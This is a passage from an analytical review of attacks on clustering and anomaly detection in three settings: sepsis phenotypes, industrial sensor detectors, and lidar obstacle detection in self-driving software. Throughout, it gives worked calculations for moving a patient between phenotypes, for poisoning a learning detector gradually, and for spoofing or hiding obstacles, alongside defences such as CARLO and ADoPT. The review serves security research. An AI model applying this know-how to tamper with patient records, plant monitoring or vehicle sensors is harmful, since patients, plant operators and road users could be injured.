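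- A single round cloud of patients has no subtypes at all, and k-means cuts it in half. With four independent variables, the silhouette score is about 0.15. Here about 20% of patients lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the cut.

The same score can therefore correspond to very different levels of risk. Real laboratory values are only partly correlated, so sepsis data could resemble either example.

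Two studies suggest that most patients fit clearly into one subtype. Seymour and colleagues reported strong separation between patients' probabilities of belonging to their own phenotype and to the others. Jung, Oetzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and longitudinal assessment of sepsis phenotypes derived from routine clinical data*, sorted 637 intensive care patients into four subgroups. The median probability of belonging to the assigned subgroup was between 0.99 and 1.00. But these probabilities are calculated as if the model has described the groups correctly, and they can be high even for groups that another hospital's data wouldn't produce.

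Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis about five days after the sepsis began. In three of the four subgroups, only 47% to 69% of the patients who were still in intensive care and had usable data were still in the same subgroup. Much of this change probably reflects patients getting better or worse, so it is weak evidence of how easily a false value would move a patient to another subgroup. However, a subgroup assigned on arrival may soon be out of date.

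### Changing one patient's phenotype

Once researchers have published the centroids, a hospital can assign new patients to phenotypes without clustering again. Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues did this for 549 patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals in *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes* (2020). They identified the patients through electronic alerts and gave each one the phenotype of the nearest SENECA centroid. The model is frozen, so an attacker would have to use obfuscation on the data of the patient they want to move to another phenotype.

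The change needed is easy to calculate. Let d₁ be the patient's distance to their own centroid and d₂ the distance to the target centroid. If the attacker alters only one variable, and the two centroids differ by g on that variable, the value has to move by

(d₂² − d₁²) / 2g.

Suppose a patient's squared distances to the α and δ centroids are d₁² = 30 and d₂² = 32. Judging by the published SENECA medians and quartiles, typical α and δ patients differ by about 1.4 standard deviations in lactate. To move the patient from α to δ, lactate would have to rise by about 0.7 standard deviations, for instance from 2.0 to 3.1 millimoles per litre. That is a believable result, and it would move the patient from the mildest group to the deadliest, as long as neither of the other two centroids is closer.

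In the first made-up example above, d₂² − d₁² is typically 25, so an attacker who changed only lactate would have to raise it almost 300-fold. Nobody would believe that value, so the attacker would have to alter many variables at once.

SENECA uses the most abnormal reading, so one false reading can make a patient look sicker, however many other readings are normal. Making a patient look healthier is harder because the attacker has to remove or alter every abnormal reading.

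Someone could also change a patient's subtype by omitting a test result, without entering a false number. According to Yoon and colleagues, more than half the values were missing for 12 of the 29 SENECA variables. If a hospital fills such gaps with estimates, the subtype would depend partly on an estimate instead of the patient's actual result.

Even with fixed centroids, one patient's records may still affect another patient's subtype. Yoon and colleagues rescaled each hospital's data using the average and spread of its own patients' values. If a hospital keeps updating this scale, false records could change the subtype assigned to a new patient.

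### Changing the phenotypes themselves

Poisoning the original research would affect every later patient, but it takes far more false data. If someone had added 100 false records to the 2,667 in SENECA's δ group, each three standard deviations too high on one variable, the centroid would have moved by only 0.11 standard deviations on that variable. Consensus clustering wouldn't have removed the false records, because each random subset would have contained about the same share of them.

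A hospital that supplies data has much more influence than someone who secretly adds 100 records. The 12 hospitals in SENECA contributed an average of about 1,700 visits each. An unusual mix of patients at one hospital might not have attracted attention, because the share of δ patients already ranged from 5% to 23% between hospitals.

Someone might be able to influence a drug trial without false data, by changing the mix of patients in it. Seymour and colleagues simulated three completed sepsis trials 10,000 times for each of several mixes of phenotypes, drawing patients at random from the real trial data. One of the trials had tested early goal-directed therapy, a set protocol for giving fluids and other support, and had found no benefit. With the original mix, 85% of the simulated trials found no difference, 15% found harm and none found a benefit. When α patients made up the majority,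 35% found a benefit. When δ patients made up half, more than 60% found harm.

These simulations assume that the phenotypes reflect real differences in how patients respond to treatment. If they do, a company could improve a trial's chances of success by recruiting at hospitals with a favourable mix of phenotypes. Every record would be genuine, so a check for falsified data would not detect this.

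### Subtypes in treatment trials

Subtypes have come closest to guiding treatment in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that sepsis often causes. In 2014, researchers divided two sets of ARDS patients into a *hyperinflammatory* group, with high levels of inflammation in the blood, and a *hypoinflammatory* group. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that in one set, 44% of the hyperinflammatory group died within 90 days, compared with 23% of the hypoinflammatory group. In the other set, the figures were 51% and 19%.

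These groups come from latent class analysis, a relative of clustering that fits a statistical model of hidden groups and gives each patient a probability of belonging to each one. Researchers later reduced the result to a formula that needs only three blood values: bicarbonate and two markers of inflammation, IL-6 and sTNFR1. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* explains that an international trial called PANTHER uses such a formula to determine each patient's group before treatment begins. Researchers had identified the groups years earlier, so the trial only applies a fixed formula to each new patient.

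PANTHER assigns treatments at random, not by group. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe*, lists simvastatin, baricitinib and usual care. But the researchers analyse the two groups separately and can stop a treatment in one group if it isn't working there. After that, a false blood value could put a patient in the wrong group, where they could receive a drug that the trial had already stopped for their actual group.

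False values could also hide a drug's benefit. Suppose a drug gives hyperinflammatory patients two extra days without organ failure and does nothing for the others. If a fifth of the patients labelled hyperinflammatory belong to the other group, the average gain falls to 1.6 days, and the trial needs about 56% more patients to detect it. Accidental laboratory errors would have the same effect.

In a sepsis trial that began in April 2026, treatment depends more directly on the patient's group. According to Syfrah, which lists clinical trials, doctors reassess each patient on day 4. They halve the dose if the patient is still hyperinflammatory and stop the treatment if the patient has become hypoinflammatory. A wrong classification on that day would change the patient's treatment.

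Faster tests may bring such rules closer to ordinary care. The newsletter iccn, in *ards just got a bedside phenotyping*, describes the PHIND study, in which 30 intensive care units used a bedside test that classified patients in under an hour. The study only observed patients, so it couldn't show whether acting on the result helps them.

Researchers still dispute whether choosing treatment by ARDS group helps patients. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* argues that no study has confirmed a benefit from selecting patients this way and that the original finding may have been a false positive. Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, consider the two groups reproducible but conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support prescribing by group as a general rule. Falsifying a patient's ARDS group would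 therefore seldom change their treatment outside a trial today.

Later systems could have more influence on treatment. In *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to summarize patients' records over time and grouped the summaries with k-means. They found six phenotypes, with 90-day death rates from 9% to 80%, and estimated that different combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs worked best in different phenotypes. These results came from old records, but if doctors followed such estimates, a false phenotype could change a drug dose within hours.

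### Who would gain from it?

Money is the most obvious motive for manipulating the data, but there is little reason to pay a hospital according to a phenotype that other hospitals can't reproduce. Billing could still distort the clusters by accident. One of the 29 SENECA variables is a count of chronic illnesses, taken from diagnosis codes in administrative records. A hospital that exaggerated those codes to earn more would also push its patients towards the β phenotype, which has the most chronic illness.

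A patient or their doctor might falsify data to get the patient into a trial that accepts only one subtype. The doctor would need to change only one record and might see it as a kindness. The three-value formula for ARDS has fewer numbers to falsify than the 29 SENECA variables, and each one affects the assigned subtype more. In a trial like PANTHER, the patient would gain little, because the trial accepts both groups and still assigns drugs at random.

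Researchers and drug companies have more at stake, since a subtype that responds to a drug could rescue a failed product. They also have easier ways than tampering with data to get the result they want, such as trying several numbers of clusters and reporting the most convenient one. An intruder who wants to hurt a patient could do so more reliably by changing a drug order or an allergy record than by changing the patient's assigned subtype.

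### Would doctors or other researchers notice?

Doctors would catch some false values because they see the patient as well as the record. For example, an alarming lactate result in someone who looks well should lead to a second test. But under SENECA's rule, the algorithm keeps using the false reading even after a second test, until someone deletes it. Doctors also can't check the phenotype itself, because no independent test shows whether a patient is "really" β or γ.

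Replication protects the phenotypes better than it protects individual patients. If someone had poisoned the SENECA data, the false phenotypes would probably not have appeared in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. But that check came seven years after the original study, and a failed replication wouldn't have shown that tampering was the cause. The earlier check, on later patients from the same 12 hospitals, would have been much less able to detect tampering, because a hospital that falsified its records the same way every year would have produced the same false pattern both times.

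Published data can contain obvious errors that reviewers miss. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a table gives one group of 161 patients a median potassium level of 140 millimoles per litre and a median sodium level of 7.2. No one could survive either level, and a typical sodium level is about 140, so the two values are apparently swapped. The combined figures for all 569 validation patients contain the same error, which suggests that it was in the data and not just in the printed table.

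These patients were in a test set, so their data weren't used to form the study's four phenotypes, and it isn't clear whether the model received the misplaced values. Still, a potassium level of 140 is about 35 times normal, while the false lactate result in the example above was only about one and a half times the true one.

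## Can an industrial anomaly detector be taught to accept bad data?

An attacker can teach an anomaly detector to accept bad data if the detector keeps learning from the readings it accepts and the attacker supplies enough of them. How many readings the attacker needs depends mainly on how quickly old readings lose their influence and how many genuine ones arrive in the meantime.

Operators retrain detectors because plants change. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two recordings from the same test plant. The plant had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one.

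### A centre that moves

The simplest detector of this kind has a single centroid and raises an alarm for any reading farther from it than a radius r. It uses every other reading to update the centroid. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed attacks on this design, which other researchers had applied to jet engine vibrations, sensor networks and especially computer traffic.

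Suppose a pump normally runs at 60°C. Its detector has learned this centre from 1,000 readings and accepts anything within a radius of 5°C. An attacker wants it to accept 80°C. Reporting 80°C straight away would raise an alarm, but a false reading of 65°C is just inside the radius and pulls the centre up slightly, so the next one can be slightly higher. The detector will accept 80°C once the centre reaches 75°C, a shift of 15°C, or three times the radius.

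Each false reading lies a distance r from the current centre, so it moves the centre by r times the weight of one reading. That weight depends on how the detector updates:

- If the centre is the average of all past readings, and there were n of them before the attack, the first false reading has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. These weights add up to at most ln(1 + i/n), so i false readings move the centre by at most r·ln(1 + i/n).
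- If every new reading has the fixed weight 1/n, older readings gradually fade. Each false reading moves the centre by r/n, and i of them move it by r·i/n.

Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker can't do better under either rule. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,100, false readings under the first rule and 3,000 under the second. Doubling the shift to six radii raises these numbers to about 402,000 and 6,000.

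A detector can also keep only its latest 1,000 readings, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. The centre then moves faster than it would with a fixed weight, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two methods as essentially the same. Each false reading pulls the centre towards itself and, at first, also replaces a genuine reading from before the attack that was helping to keep the centre in place.

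| How the detector updates its centre | False readings needed | Time at one reading a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past readings | About 19,100 | 13 days |
| Fixed weight of 1/1,000 for each new reading | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| Average of the latest 1,000 readings | About 1,700 | 28 hours |

Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored reading most similar to the new one, which should keep the stored set varied. In simulations with 100 stored readings, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster when each reading had more features.

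A long memory makes the attack harder, but it also stops the detector from keeping up with legitimate changes. A short memory makes the attack easier and can also hide a fault when nobody is attacking. Suppose a worn bearing gradually warms the pump by 15°C over three months. With a reading every minute and a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the centre trails the temperature by only about 0.1°C, so the detector treats the fault as normal. If the centre is instead the average of all past readings, it falls 5°C behind after about two months, and the detector raises the alarm.

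An attacker who moves the only centre by three radii has to keep falsifying the pump's true readings of around 60°C, which are now far outside the radius and would set off the alarm. Sometimes false alarms are the goal, though, since operators may switch off a detector that raises too many.

A detector with several clusters, such as one for each operating mode, is a better target for an attacker. Each cluster has its own n, and a rarely used mode may have only 50 readings. With a fixed weight of 1/50, 150 false readings would move that cluster's centre by three radii. The detector would still accept normal readings in the other modes.

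### Honest readings pull it back

The attacker has so far supplied every reading. Suppose instead that they supply a share ν, and that the remaining readings are honest and still average 60°C. Once the centre has moved by a distance D, a false reading pushes it r/n further and an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. These effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives

D = rν/(1 − ν).

On average, the centre never moves past this point, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the readings can move the pump's centre by about 0.26°C, and one who controls 20% can move it by 1.25°C. To move it by three radii, an attacker would need to control 75% of the readings.

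The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest readings. With the centre at 61.25°C, it rejects anything below 56.25°C, so the coolest honest readings no longer pull the centre back. But they do cause false alarms, which can serve as a warning. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the detector stop learning and return to a safe earlier state if it rejects more than a share α of the honest readings. The limit on the shift then becomes

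r(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the simpler formula. It requires legitimate readings to be spread evenly around the original centre, and someone has to identify which alarms are false.

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on requests to a research institute's web server. They used 2,950 ordinary requests and examples of 20 known attacks, and assumed the attacker knew the detector and its data exactly. In one test, the attacker supplied all of the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests. Replacing at most 35% of the stored requests was enough to make the detector accept any of the attacks.

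When legitimate requests kept arriving, the formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation, the attack predicted to need 15.2% succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. In the 2012 journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov also simulated the attack predicted to need 5.5%, which succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

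The formula worked well, but these attacks were easy to get accepted. They looked so much like ordinary requests that the centre had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii, far less than in the pump example.

Genuine readings also protect a single pump much less than a web server. A server receives requests from many people, but the pump's temperature may come from one sensor, and whoever controls that sensor supplies every reading. Genuine readings can limit the attack if the detector combines data from several pumps or several sensors. Suppose the detector combines many sensors and accepts readings within a distance of 5 from its center, and ordinary variation in the other sensors accounts for a distance of 4. The attacker can then move their sensor's value by only 3, because 3² + 4² = 5².

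### Poisoning a neural detector

Research on attacking industrial detectors mostly concerns neural networks, not clustering. Much of it uses recordings from SWaT, a small but working water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days when researchers staged 36 attacks.

Kravchik and colleagues attacked a detector that uses an autoencoder trained on normal readings and raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs new readings poorly. The system regularly retrains the autoencoder on only the data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, but the detector and the plant's controller receive the same values from that sensor. The attacker might report a low water level so that the controller overfills a tank, but the detector receives the same false level and would normally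 raise an alarm.

To get the detector to accept a planned false signal, the attacker first feeds it milder ones. Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of choosing these milder signals. The simpler method moves in steps from the normal signal towards the planned false one, and takes a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alarm. The other calculates how each change would affect the detector's network after retraining.

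The experiments simulated seven of the SWaT attacks by altering recorded data. When the detector examined only two consecutive readings, the simpler poisoning method hid all seven attacks and the other hid six. With 30 consecutive readings, the simpler method hid six and the other hid four. Hiding an attack took between one and 39 poisoned stretches of signal.

Lowering the alarm threshold also made many attacks fail, and on this recording it could be cut to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Another defence was to run two detectors, one on short sequences and one on long ones. On an artificial signal, it took eight poisoned stretches to fool the first detector, five to fool the second, and 62 to fool both.

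An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), reported more encouraging results for the same kind of detector. It tested ten SWaT attacks and found no successful poisoning for most of them, even after making the false values less extreme. For three attacks, adding two related sensors to the model prevented poisoning completely.

The later result is less alarming than it looks. Kravchik and colleagues' detectors each monitored only three or four of the 51 signals the plant records. A detector that also monitored related pumps and flow meters would have more chances to detect a false water level, because the level might not match the other readings. The attack was also too slow to compute in real time, and nobody tested it on the running plant.

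### Bad records in the archive

An attacker doesn't have to influence a detector gradually if the archive used to train it already contains bad records. Bad records can also get into the archive by accident, for instance if someone gets the times of an earlier attack slightly wrong and labels part of it as normal operation.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT data by adding attack records to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. One of the detectors, CBLOF, clusters the training records and scores a new record by its distance from a large cluster. The others included two autoencoders and several methods that compare a record with its nearest neighbours.

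The added records did the most harm to detectors based on distance or local density. PCA, a one-class SVM, HBOS and Isolation Forest remained relatively stable, but CBLOF did not. None of the four stable methods compares a record directly with its nearest neighbours. The autoencoders fell between the two groups. A detector's accuracy with clean training data didn't predict how robust it was to bad data.

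The test may overestimate the damage. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records between training and testing without keeping them in time order. The attack records added to the training data could therefore include one nearly identical to a test record, measured a second earlier in the same attack. At the 10% level, they added about 27,700 attack records, nearly three quarters of those set aside for training. If the attack were of a new kind, the training data would not contain these near-duplicates.

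In another respect, the test favoured the detectors because the researchers set each alarm threshold using clean data in which every attack was labelled. Few plants have such data.

Ozbek and colleagues also added random noise to normal records, and this had little effect. But they altered at most 10% of the records, and the noise was only about 15% of each sensor's usual variation.

### Hiding from a finished detector

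A frozen detector can't learn from false readings, but an attacker can still alter the readings it checks. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studied this on a simulated water network with 43 signals and on 82 sensors from WADI, a real water distribution testbed. The attacker sits between the plant's controllers and its monitoring system, so the controllers still receive the true readings while the detector receives altered ones.

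They compared three ways to hide an attack:

1. *Replay* sends the detector old readings from normal operation.
2. *Search* uses full knowledge of the detector to find changes that prevent an alarm.
3. *Imitation* uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on normal readings, to make abnormal ones look normal. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works.

The table shows how much of the time under attack the main detector, an autoencoder, flagged correctly.

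| Method | Readings the attacker can alter | Simulated network | WADI testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | All | 0% | 7% |
| Search | All | 14% | 7% |
| Imitation | All | 14% | 31% |
| Replay | Those from one controller | 36% | 64% |
| Search | Those from one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Imitation | Those from one controller | 34% | 36% |

Replaying old, normal readings works well if the attacker can replace every signal. It would probably fool a clustering detector too, because the replayed readings are normal. But replaying only some signals can make detection more likely, since the old values may not fit the current ones. When the researchers picked individual sensors in the simulated network, replay raised the chance of detection until it covered about 40 of the 43 signals.

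Imitation also worked against two other types of neural network in the simulated network. Erba and colleagues then tested search and imitation at the WADI plant while it was running. The detector flagged four of five unhidden manipulations, but none when the researchers hid them with either method. In this test the attacker could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the plant's network.

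### Stored pictures of normal products

Factories also use anomaly detectors to find scratches, dents and other defects in photographs of their products. PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced, stores many examples of normal appearance instead of a single centre:

1. A neural network that has already learned from ordinary photographs describes each small patch of each defect-free image as a list of numbers.
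2. PatchCore keeps a selection of these descriptions, because a few hundred images can produce about 200,000. It repeatedly adds the patch that differs most from those it has already kept.
3. When a new image arrives, PatchCore compares each patch with the stored ones. The most unusual patch determines the score of the whole image.

*Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes the second step as k-center clustering. This step keeps real patches instead of averages, so a bad image can't gradually shift a centre. But if a photograph of a scratched product ends up among the defect-free images, the selection is very likely to keep at least one scratched patch, because those patches look unlike everything else. A later product with a similar scratch then closely matches a stored patch and may pass inspection. Ackerman and colleagues showed that k-means has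 the same problem when it chooses the most distant records as starting centroids.

Averaging the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, as in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), would make this attack harder. If one stored patch matches the scratch exactly and the other eight are at a distance of 10, the average is still 8.9. An attacker would need several scratched patches close enough to the later scratch to match it, but different enough from one another for the selection to keep them. This is inferred from how the method works, and the actual risk would depend on the images and the threshold.

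*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) adjusts distances for the normal variation in the data and builds its stored set in batches to save memory. It also selects the most distant patches, so it would probably keep a stray scratch.

Another method, *That's BAD* (2023), doesn't need a defect-free training set. It clusters similar patches across images of both normal and defective products and looks for patches that don't fit. A rare scratch should stand out, but a scratch that appears on many products could look normal.

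### Would an intruder bother?

An intruder who falsifies a sensor may be able to cause damage without fooling the detector. For example, a false water level can make a controller overfill a tank even if an alarm sounds. The researchers who staged the SWaT attacks usually didn't hide the effects, according to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019).

Attackers need to hide when the damage takes longer than operators need to respond. In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported water level rises by a millimetre a second, so a false rise of half a metre takes more than eight minutes. An operator warned early could check the tank and stop the pump. Erba and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while sending false readings to hide the change. Someone who steals a little fuel every day, or a supplier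 who wants to hide a worn part until its warranty ends, also needs to avoid detection for a long time.

Even then, poisoning is often the harder way to hide an attack. An intruder who controls everything the detector receives can replay old readings immediately instead of spending days or weeks retraining it. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who controls only a sensor, as in Kravchik and colleagues' study, because the false value that misleads the controller also reaches the detector. The attack works only if the detector keeps learning, the attacker has enough time to change it gradually, and few other sensors would contradict the false one.

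## Can a vehicle's sensors be made to invent, merge or lose an obstacle?

Researchers have made driving software detect nonexistent obstacles and miss real ones, both in simulations and on an actual vehicle. In most of these attacks, the clustering step worked as designed but received bad input from the laser scanner or a neural network.

### From laser points to a braking decision

The simplest way to find obstacles in a point cloud is to cluster the points directly. The software first removes the points on the road surface, which would otherwise link all the obstacles standing on it. It then joins any two points closer than a set distance and draws a box around each group. This is single linkage with a fixed cutoff, so it is vulnerable to bridging. If the cutoff is 50 centimetres and two pedestrians stand 1.4 metres apart, two false points in the gap are enough to put both in one box.

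Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses a neural network to score the scene before any clustering. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe the steps:

1. The software uses a detailed map to discard points that lie off the road.
2. It divides the area within 60 metres into 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide. Eight numbers describe each cell, including how many points it contains and their average and greatest height.
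3. The network gives each cell an *objectness* value, which is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and a *positiveness* value, which is a confidence score. It also estimates where the obstacle's centre is and what type of obstacle it is.
4. The clustering step keeps cells with an objectness above 0.5 and uses the estimated centres to link them into groups. It keeps a group only if its average positiveness is above 0.1.
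5. The software draws a box around the points in each remaining group.
6. A tracker matches boxes from one scan to the next to estimate speed and direction. Other modules predict where each obstacle will go and decide whether to stop, yield or change lanes.

A small change in a score can alter the box. Suppose a pedestrian covers four cells with objectness values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The clustering step uses the first three, but if the third value falls to 0.49, only two cells remain and the box shrinks. However, false points between two cars don't automatically join them in Apollo, because the grouping depends on the estimated centres, not distance alone.

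| Grouping error | Effect on the box | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| False cluster | A box appears on an empty stretch of road | The vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Merged clusters | One box covers two obstacles and the gap between them | The vehicle stops at a gap it could have used, or misjudges how one of the obstacles is moving |
| Split cluster | One obstacle gets several boxes, each with its own speed | The vehicle predicts the wrong movement, or ignores a part that has too few points |
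| Missing cluster | There is no box | The vehicle drives on |

A merged cluster can be as dangerous as a missing one. Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van at 1.5 metres per second, and the software puts both in one box. One side of the box stays still while the other moves with the pedestrian, so the centre moves at 0.75 metres per second. If the tracker uses the centre, it reports a van moving slowly forward instead of a person walking into the road.

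### False points that look like a car

Cao and colleagues studied an attacker who shines laser pulses at the scanner from the roadside or from another car. The scanner records the pulses as reflections, which adds false points to the point cloud. In the laboratory, they could reliably add about 60 points. They then inserted false points into recorded scans from a drive in California and tried to make Apollo detect an obstacle a few metres ahead.

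Replaying recorded false signals never worked, nor did placing them at 100 different angles or trying 100 random patterns of 160 points. A real car at that distance can return a thousand points and spans a much wider angle.

The researchers then let a program adjust the position and height of the false points to minimize

Σ (1 − P × O) × M.

The sum is over the grid cells. P and O are a cell's positiveness and objectness, and M is a weight that is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle. The total is lowest when both scores are close to 1 around that spot. The clustering step checks these two scores.

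The program often got stuck at poor solutions, so the researchers started it from many different positions. That raised the average success rate across attacks with different numbers of points from 18.9% to 43.3%. Attacks with 60 points succeeded about 75% of the time. When the researchers added the same false points to the next 15 scans as the car moved, a period of about 1.5 seconds, the success rate stayed above 75% on average.

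The network was the main weak point, because it gave high scores to a pattern with far too few points for a nearby car. But the grouping step made the fake obstacle bigger. In one case the attacker added 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283. The others were reflections from the road. Apollo had flattened the scene into a grid, which lost much of the information about height, so Cao and colleagues recommend removing the ground points first.

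In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle stopped a car travelling at 43 km/h within a second. The simulator doesn't model physics, so the car did exactly what the software planned. Most real cars can't brake that hard, but a real one would still have braked sharply. In a second scenario, a car waiting at a red light stayed where it was after the light turned green, because Apollo needs 15 metres to drive around a stationary obstacle and the false one was closer.

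### Why so few points are enough

This attacker knew everything about Apollo's network. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found a weakness that an attacker can use without such knowledge. A real car can return very few points if it is far away or mostly hidden by another car. Networks learn to recognize such cars, but they don't learn that a nearby car in plain view can't return so few points.

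To test this explanation, the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Three detectors still reported a car every time, and almost all confidence scores changed by less than 10%. The same happened with 100 distant cars.

An attacker can therefore copy the points of a partly hidden car. Researchers inserted such copies into about 15,000 recorded scans. With more than 60 false points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors tested. One was a later version of Apollo, which groups cells in its final stage. The other two were PointPillars and PointRCNN, whose networks propose boxes directly, so clustering can't explain the attack's success against them.

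Adding fakes to the training data helped only a little. It lowered the success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, and both became much worse at finding real cars that were hard to see. Sun and colleagues got better results with two defences based on how light travels:

- *CARLO* checks each box after detection. A real car blocks the laser, so few points should lie behind it. If a box contains 60 points and 900 others lie behind it in the same directions, about 94% of the points are in the wrong place for a solid car. In doubtful cases, CARLO also measures how much of the box is empty space. It reduced the average success rate to 5.5%.
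- *SVF* is a redesigned network that first scores every point from the scanner's own viewpoint, where it is clear which objects hide others. It reduced the rate to 2.3% but was slightly worse at finding real cars.

Both results assume an attacker who can add at most 200 points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) later added more than 6,000 points to scans from an older scanner. A fake obstacle that dense might pass CARLO's checks, because false points can replace the genuine ones that would otherwise appear behind it.

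### Using clusters to find fakes

A false object usually appears out of nowhere, while a real one has been in view for a while. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, use clustering to look for this difference:

1. ADoPT estimates how each point has moved over the last ten scans. It uses DBSCAN to find clusters and favours estimates in which the points of a cluster move together.
2. It uses those movements to predict the next scan.
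3. When the next scan arrives, ADoPT mixes the predicted points with the measured ones and runs DBSCAN on the mixture.
4. It deletes every cluster that contains a predicted point. A cluster that remains has no history and may be fake.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, which checks whether a detector's boxes move consistently. The table shows the results for fakes made of up to 200 points.

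| Method | Clean scans wrongly flagged | Fake cars found | Fake cyclists found | Fake pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND, another detector | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |

For sparser fake cars of up to 64 points, ADoPT found 85.4% and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean scans.

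CARLO stopped nearly all the fakes in the study by Sun and colleagues, but it did no better than chance in this test, which used scans from a different dataset. A defence that works on one dataset can fail on another. This test also counted whole scans instead of boxes, so a single wrongly flagged box may have been enough to flag a scan.

ADoPT's false alarm rate is also too high for it to control the brakes. At ten scans a second, a rate of 4.5% means about 1,600 false alarms an hour. Each check took 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. Cho and colleagues could cut the time to 0.7 seconds with some loss of accuracy. They also chose the DBSCAN settings separately for dense and sparse fakes, but in a real attack the kind of fake wouldn't be known in advance.

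Most of ADoPT's misses happened when the false points touched a real object. DBSCAN then merged the two, which gave the fake the real object's history. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That holds for a fake behind a parked car, but false points on the side facing traffic could extend the car's bounding box into the lane. The study didn't test that case.

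### Objects that disappear

An attacker can hide an object without interfering with the scanner. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed the shape of a box until Apollo failed to detect it. They used a program to search for a shape that lowered the positiveness of the cells the object covered, so that the clustering step would discard that group of cells.

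In simulations, objects 50 centimetres across went undetected in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle, and objects 75 centimetres across in 23 of 45. When the attack didn't use knowledge of the network, the counts were 28 and 16. The researchers then printed an object and drove past it with a scanner on a car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans, and missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18.

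The scanner measured the object correctly and the clustering step applied its usual rule, but the network had given that step the wrong scores. Software that clusters the points directly would probably have found the object, because it has no confidence score for an attacker to lower.

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) hid whole cars from three neural detectors by placing a small printed object within 20 centimetres of each car. The object had less than a thousandth of the car's volume, and the attack succeeded up to 90% of the time. Direct clustering would probably just merge the object with the car and make the bounding box slightly larger.

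But direct clustering has no protection against an attacker who removes the points themselves. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, using a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, another open-source system. The vehicle was set to find obstacles by clustering nearby points, and it normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the researchers jammed the scanner with laser light, most of the inflatable car's points disappeared, and the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h.

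In a second test, they used false points to simulate a wall in front of the vehicle, which was travelling at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and didn't move again until the attack ended.

The scanner was the weak point in both tests, since no clustering method can group points that are missing. The false wall also shows a drawback of direct clustering, which counts any dense enough group of points as an obstacle, whatever its shape. Apollo's network had ignored the crude patterns in the 2019 study, so a neural network can reject some simple fakes, but attackers can also manipulate the scores it produces.

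### Newer scanners and moving cars

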